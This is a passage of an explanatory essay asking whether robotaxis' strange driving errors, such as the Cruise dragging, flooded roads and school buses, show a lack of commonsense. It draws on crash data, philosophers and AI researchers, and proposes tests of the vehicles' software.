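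They also object to shifting risk onto particular people. Suppose a new technology cuts a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Fewer people die overall, but pedestrians bear more risk for the benefit of people in cars.

Waymo's data show no such shift for the groups it tracks. Injury crashes have fallen by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, but their estimate is based on three crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers. The strange errors threaten other groups, such as road workers behind a line of cones, children crossing to a school bus and patients waiting for an ambulance. Nobody publishes a rate for any of these groups, so the objection remains unanswered for them.

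The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different choices. Crash rates help a city decide whether it is better off with Waymo's fleet, but not whether Waymo should repair a known fault, because the alternative then is the same fleet without the fault. Liability also doesn't have to keep a good fleet off the road. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes they counted, so a company with that record could probably afford to compensate the people its cars negligently injure.

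The conflict arises when a fault is dangerous and nobody can repair it quickly, as with the closed-lane entries that led to California's freeway ban. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes, but that figure comes from city streets. The ban protects road workers but also sends some passengers back to human drivers on the same freeways. Without a crash rate for Waymo's freeway driving, nobody can calculate whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

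## Whether strange errors show a lack of understanding

Whether driverless cars understand anything matters more for predicting what they will do in situations nobody has recorded yet than for deciding whether to allow them in a city, which can be done without knowing the answer. If their strange errors come from a general lack of commonsense, new ones will keep appearing in new places, but if each comes from a specific fault, such as a bad number or a missing map label, engineers may eventually fix them all.

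The argument from strange errors has three premises: (1) the vehicle made an error; (2) a sober, attentive, licensed driver would almost never make that error in the same situation; and (3) the best explanation for this difference is that the driver has commonsense knowledge that the vehicle lacks.

### The first two premises

The first premise fails when someone other than the software made the mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a remote worker answered its question incorrectly. The incident is weak evidence about what the software knows, though it does show that the software needed help.

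People often drive into floods and pass school buses, so the second premise is false or badly overstated for those errors. Critics who don't check it risk what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The premise is more plausible for the Cruise dragging, the eight laps of a parking lot and the empty cars that honked at each other.

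Where the second premise fails, the car may still lack the knowledge, because people and cars can make the same error for different reasons.

### Why critics infer missing commonsense

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that neural networks learn statistical associations in their training examples, and that some of these are shortcuts that give the right answer for the wrong reason. The shortcuts work on examples like the training data but fail elsewhere. Because the networks make "non-humanlike errors" and tiny changes to an image can fool them, Mitchell infers that they do not understand their data, "at least not in the human sense".

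In the essay *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (The Next Web, 2021), Mitchell applies this to objects in the road. A driver rolls over a paper bag, steers around broken glass, stops for a dog and drives straight at pigeons, expecting them to fly off. A little general knowledge about what is sharp, what is alive and what can fly also helps the driver deal with unfamiliar objects. Mitchell thinks that probably neither more training data nor more rules will give cars this ability.

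In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus contrasts memorising with reasoning. A driver who has rarely seen a parade can see that the street is full of people and decide to wait, but software trained to recognise individual pedestrians may fail to match anything in the crowd to its examples. Marcus first gave this example in 2016, and in 2023 he cited the Cruise car in wet concrete as a new case of the same problem.

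Davis, Marcus's co-author, suggests that the knowledge might be missing because children learn the basics of the physical and social worlds by interacting with them, and most computers don't. A robotaxi is a partial exception, because it moves around and records what happens next. But it can't pick up a cone, wade into a puddle or ask a police officer what is going on.

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings argues that driving software, like a language model, makes statistical guesses and can't assess whether they are good enough. One example is a Cruise car that began a left turn in June 2022, then braked in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius, which was going too fast to turn, hit the Cruise car, injuring passengers in both. After the dragging in 2023, Cummings said that such cars "have no knowledge, they don't reason", according to Marketplace's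 *Progress toward driverless car future hits brakes* (2023).

The left-turn crash is good evidence that the car lacked a piece of knowledge, since any driver knows that a fast car can't take a tight corner. But engineers could express that knowledge as a formula. A car going around a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. At 35 mph on a 12-metre curve (both invented figures), that is about 20 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. A check using this formula would have ruled out the prediction without giving the car any wider understanding of traffic.

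Cummings's general claim is too strong for current robotaxis. Waymo's software contacts a remote worker for help when a situation is ambiguous, so it has some measure of its own uncertainty. Cummings also writes that the cars stop when they can no longer resolve uncertainty, which they could not do without such a measure. The measure may well be poor, as Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly the situations it has not learned.

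The critics have a stronger argument when they point to the whole pattern of errors, because a single bad forecast can have many causes. If errors keep appearing in situations that people find easy but the training data don't cover, a missing general ability explains them more simply than a long list of unrelated faults.

The known cases fit this pattern only partly, because fire engines, school buses and roadworks are everyday sights. Koopman would still call them edge cases, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data. He says that unless equipment has failed, any mistake by a driverless car must "by definition" involve one. Under that definition, no error could count as evidence against the idea that the car lacked examples.

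### Rival explanations

A strange error can also come from limited sensors, an outdated or incomplete map, a badly weighted penalty in the planner, conflicting rules, or caution that the designers intended. For each main case, the table gives the explanation that the public record best supports.

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | Poor lidar view led to the wrong crash category; nothing combined the later signs of a person underneath | Good |
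| San Antonio flood | Probably a badly weighted cost | Poor |
| Wet concrete | Probably a missed road closure | Poor |
| Phoenix utility pole | Damage score too low, and no hard edge on the map | Good |
| Gates and chains | Limited detection in some cases, wrong response in others | Fair |
| Zoox at the Las Vegas fire | Limited detection of smoke | Fair |
| Stopping in front of fire engines | Caution applied where stopping does harm | Fair |
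| Tempe | Software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, then delayed braking | Good |
| Articulated bus | Assumption about the hidden front section outweighed the visible rear | Good |
| Towed pickup | Wrong forecast from the pickup's angle | Good |
| Cone on the hood | Blocked view and deliberate caution | Fair |
| Parking lot laps | Probably a route planner that ignored its own failures | Poor |
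| Honking | A warning meant for human drivers, used on empty cars | Good |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Conflicting rules | Good |
| Closed freeway lanes | Wrong priorities, missed closures or both | Fair |
| San Francisco power cut | Deliberate caution and too few remote workers | Good |

Some of the most memorable cases, including the flood, the wet concrete and the parking lot, are poorly documented. Tempe, the articulated bus and the towed pickup are better evidence for the third premise. In all three, the sensors detected the object but the software predicted its movement wrongly, and none of the five rival explanations fully accounts for that error. The missing knowledge is also specific in each case. For the pickup, it is that a towed truck goes where the tow truck goes.

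A badly set weight in a planner can itself be a case of missing knowledge, because the weights encode some of the planner's knowledge. "The damage score was too low" and "the software lacked the knowledge that this pole was solid" may describe the same fault. The two explanations compete only if the software had other knowledge about poles that would normally have corrected the score, and the published records rarely show whether it did.

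One weakness of the commonsense explanation is that it is vague. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that people who call for AI with commonsense don't make clear what having it would mean. An explanation that vague can account for any error, so the third premise is worth testing only when it specifies a particular piece of knowledge.

### Errors that hide knowledge

The psychologist Chaz Firestone warns in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a failure does not by itself show a lack of knowledge. A system's performance can fall short of its competence, as when someone who knows the past tense of "swim" says "swimmed" by accident.

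In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect things to fall. Their poor control of their hands hides this when they drop their favourite toys. Removing such an obstacle can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

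Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. An experiment by Zhou and Firestone is an example of the second. Image networks had labelled meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel", which seems less absurd given that they had to pick from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

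Researchers could apply the same method to the Cruise dragging. They would give licensed drivers only the information the software had: a pedestrian's track that had just ended, a side impact, an unclassified object beside the car and then a mismatch in wheel speeds. The drivers would then choose "pull over" or "stop". If most chose "pull over", the software had too little information for commonsense to help, but if most chose "stop", it had enough and failed to use it. Many would probably stop, because a pedestrian who disappears just before an impact is alarming even when described only in text.

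Firestone's distinction does not by itself show that the cars understand what they get wrong. Researchers found evidence that babies expect objects to fall. Making the same case for the Waymo in San Antonio would take similar evidence, such as a forecast by its software that deep water would float the car. Without that evidence, calling the error a performance failure is as much a guess as calling it ignorance. Even if the software has the knowledge, it doesn't protect people in the car's path unless it affects how the car drives.

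Some of the failures Firestone discusses seem to be real gaps. Nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but they did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. None of the three adjustments accounts for this failure. Different training closed other gaps. Many networks classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, but they relied on shape after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object. A car that doesn't judge the depth of water today may therefore use a design that could learn to do so with different training.

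### Real patterns and human illusions

Buckner (2020) questions whether a bizarre error has to be baseless. The errors come from adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. For instance, stickers on a stop sign can make software classify it as a yield sign.

Buckner describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on altered images with labels that looked wrong to people. The network then labelled ordinary photographs correctly, so the alterations must have carried information about real objects that people couldn't see. Buckner suggests that some of the patterns carrying this information may be artefacts, which are systematic by-products of how an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, which can mislead a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure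 speed.

The towed pickup is an example of a real pattern misleading a machine, since the direction a truck faces nearly always predicts where it will go. But people use that pattern too, and most of the known road errors were caused by something people can see. Buckner's point may apply better to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Cummings wrote in 2023 that its cause was still a mystery.

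People also make perceptual errors that would seem bizarre by the standards of a machine. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has arrowheads pointing inward. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them, but nobody concludes from this that people don't understand length.

The critics have a good reply: people who have measured the lines in a visual illusion trust the measurement over how the lines look. The Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, by contrast, kept trying to slow down even though the "light" never got any closer. A misperception is poor evidence of missing understanding if it is brief, but much better evidence if it persists despite a lot of contrary information.

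### Detecting the water and driving in

Critics might say that a car that detects water and drives in gives stronger evidence of missing commonsense than one that never detects it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this is right:

new odds = old odds × P(error if the knowledge is missing) / P(error if it is present)

Suppose we start with even odds that the software lacks the knowledge that deep water disables cars. All the figures here are invented.

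| Evidence | P(error) if missing | P(error) if present | New probability that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not detect the water | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| Detected it and drove in | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| The same, on a road where the planner overrates the danger of stopping | 50% | 30% | 63% |

If a car drives into floodwater it failed to detect, the error is only weak evidence that the car doesn't understand the danger, because blurred or blocked sensors affect cars that understand it and cars that don't about equally. Detecting the water and driving in anyway is much stronger evidence, but much less so if the car had another reason to keep going. Similarly, if a human driver saw a flood and drove into it, few of us would conclude that the driver knew nothing about water, because the driver was probably in a hurry.

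Waymo's name for the hazard, a "potentially untraversable flooded lane", may suggest that the software knows more about water than it does. Mitchell's 2021 paper quotes a 1976 warning by the AI researcher Drew McDermott against "wishful mnemonics", names that suggest a program does more than it does. McDermott said that a programmer who has called a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anything still shows that it understands. If Waymo's category were called G0034, we would know only that it could make a car slow down without stopping on faster roads. The category might be linked to forecasts about depth and floating, or to nothing else.

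### One ability or many

Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows only that the vehicle lacks one piece of knowledge. Critics often conclude that the cars lack commonsense altogether, which would follow only if commonsense were a single ability.

Children develop the parts of commonsense at different ages. According to Mitchell's essay in The Next Web, babies show at two to five months that they expect hidden objects to still exist. At nine to 15 months they start to grasp what another person can see, and by 18 months they can recognise that someone needs help. Driverless cars can also have some of these abilities without others. Cruise's software kept a record of the hidden front of a bus but not of a pedestrian under the car.

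A critic can answer that commonsense is mainly the ability to apply the right fact in a new situation, rather than a stock of facts. Mitchell's definition includes both. The ability to apply facts could be a single thing, and the Cruise dragging suggests that the software lacked it in that case, because it had several relevant signals and did not combine them.

Koopman suggests that drivers in an unfamiliar situation sometimes notice that something feels wrong and reduce their risk while they think, without necessarily understanding what is happening. If this accounts for much of people's advantage over driverless cars, a more reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations could prevent many strange errors, even if the cars knew nothing about concrete or fire hoses.

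### Driving well without understanding

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing something well without grasping why it works. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* gives the example of a cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick gets more food this way but doesn't need to know that. Alan Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. A car could presumably stop for every school bus without representing anything about why children need protection.

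Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than average drivers do, so they are competent at most city driving, whatever they understand. Critics who predicted that cars without commonsense could not drive safely at scale were therefore wrong either in thinking that avoiding ordinary crashes requires commonsense or in thinking that the cars have none.

Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees. As a machine's competence grows, the claim that it comprehends nothing becomes less persuasive. If that is right, whether driverless cars understand may not be a yes-or-no question.

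In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) accepts that reliable results can matter more than whether a machine thinks, but he says the real danger is "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". A robotaxi's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, is supposed to mark the limits of its competence. A company can exclude snow or freeways in advance, but it can't list every event like a person being trapped under the car. Understanding would be most useful in those events, where neither a rule nor a similar example exists.

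### Tests that could tell the difference

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends testing AI on new variations of a problem, separating performance from competence, and analysing the types of failure. Companies could do all of this for robotaxis in simulation, where a failure hurts nobody.

After engineers train a car to stay out of freeway lanes closed by cones, testers could present new variants of that hazard, changing its appearance and its meaning separately.

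| Test scene | If the car learned what cones look like | If it learned what a closure is |
|---|---|---|
| Cones close a lane on another freeway | Stays out | Stays out |
| Flares and a parked patrol car close a lane | Drives in | Stays out |
| Cones stand beside an open lane, waiting for collection | Avoids the lane | Uses the lane |

The last two rows are the informative ones. Koopman offers a similar pair with stop signs, in which the objects are nearly the same but the right behaviour differs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let them cross, then go. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Koopman also cites a March 2026 Wired report that a school district tried to help train Waymos to stop for school buses and failed. If retraining doesn't fix even the original hazard, there is little point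 in testing the variants yet.

**Probes of what the software predicts.** Researchers infer a baby's expectations from how long it stares. With a car they could read them directly, because its prediction network assigns probabilities to what will happen next. One measure of surprise is

surprise = −log₂(probability the software gave to what happened)

An outcome with a probability of one in two scores 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 scores about 10. Testers could show the software two simulated scenes, one where a towed pickup follows the tow truck and one where the pickup drives off by itself. If the software represents towing, the second scene should score much higher. Testers could also have a pedestrian disappear under a stopped car and check whether the software still gives a high probability to someone being there 30 seconds later.

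Such probes need controls. Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The horse was reading the questioner's face, and failed when it couldn't see the face. More recently, an AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams. For floods, the control would be a scene with the same rain and dark sky but no standing water. A car that refused to enter that scene would be reacting to the weather. Developers should also not see the test in advance, since Mitchell warns in an essay that a program trained for a test of commonsense may pass it without having commonsense.

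The pattern of a car's errors can suggest whether it lacks a concept or fails to detect objects. A car that fails at chains, caution tape and overhead wires, which are all thin, but obeys cones and officers probably has a detection problem. If it detects tape, cones, flares and an officer's raised hand but drives past all of them, it more likely lacks the idea that people can close a road. Testers could use error consistency to check whether failures occur together more often in scenes that mean the same thing or in scenes that look alike. *Understanding Is a Process* similarly recommends a series of tests along several dimensions of understanding.

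The incidents so far suggest both kinds of cluster, but there are too few to be sure, and nobody has published how often the cars handled similar scenes correctly. Outsiders can't run the probes, which require access to the software's forecasts. NHTSA could ask for the probe results before it accepts that a recall has fixed the problem.
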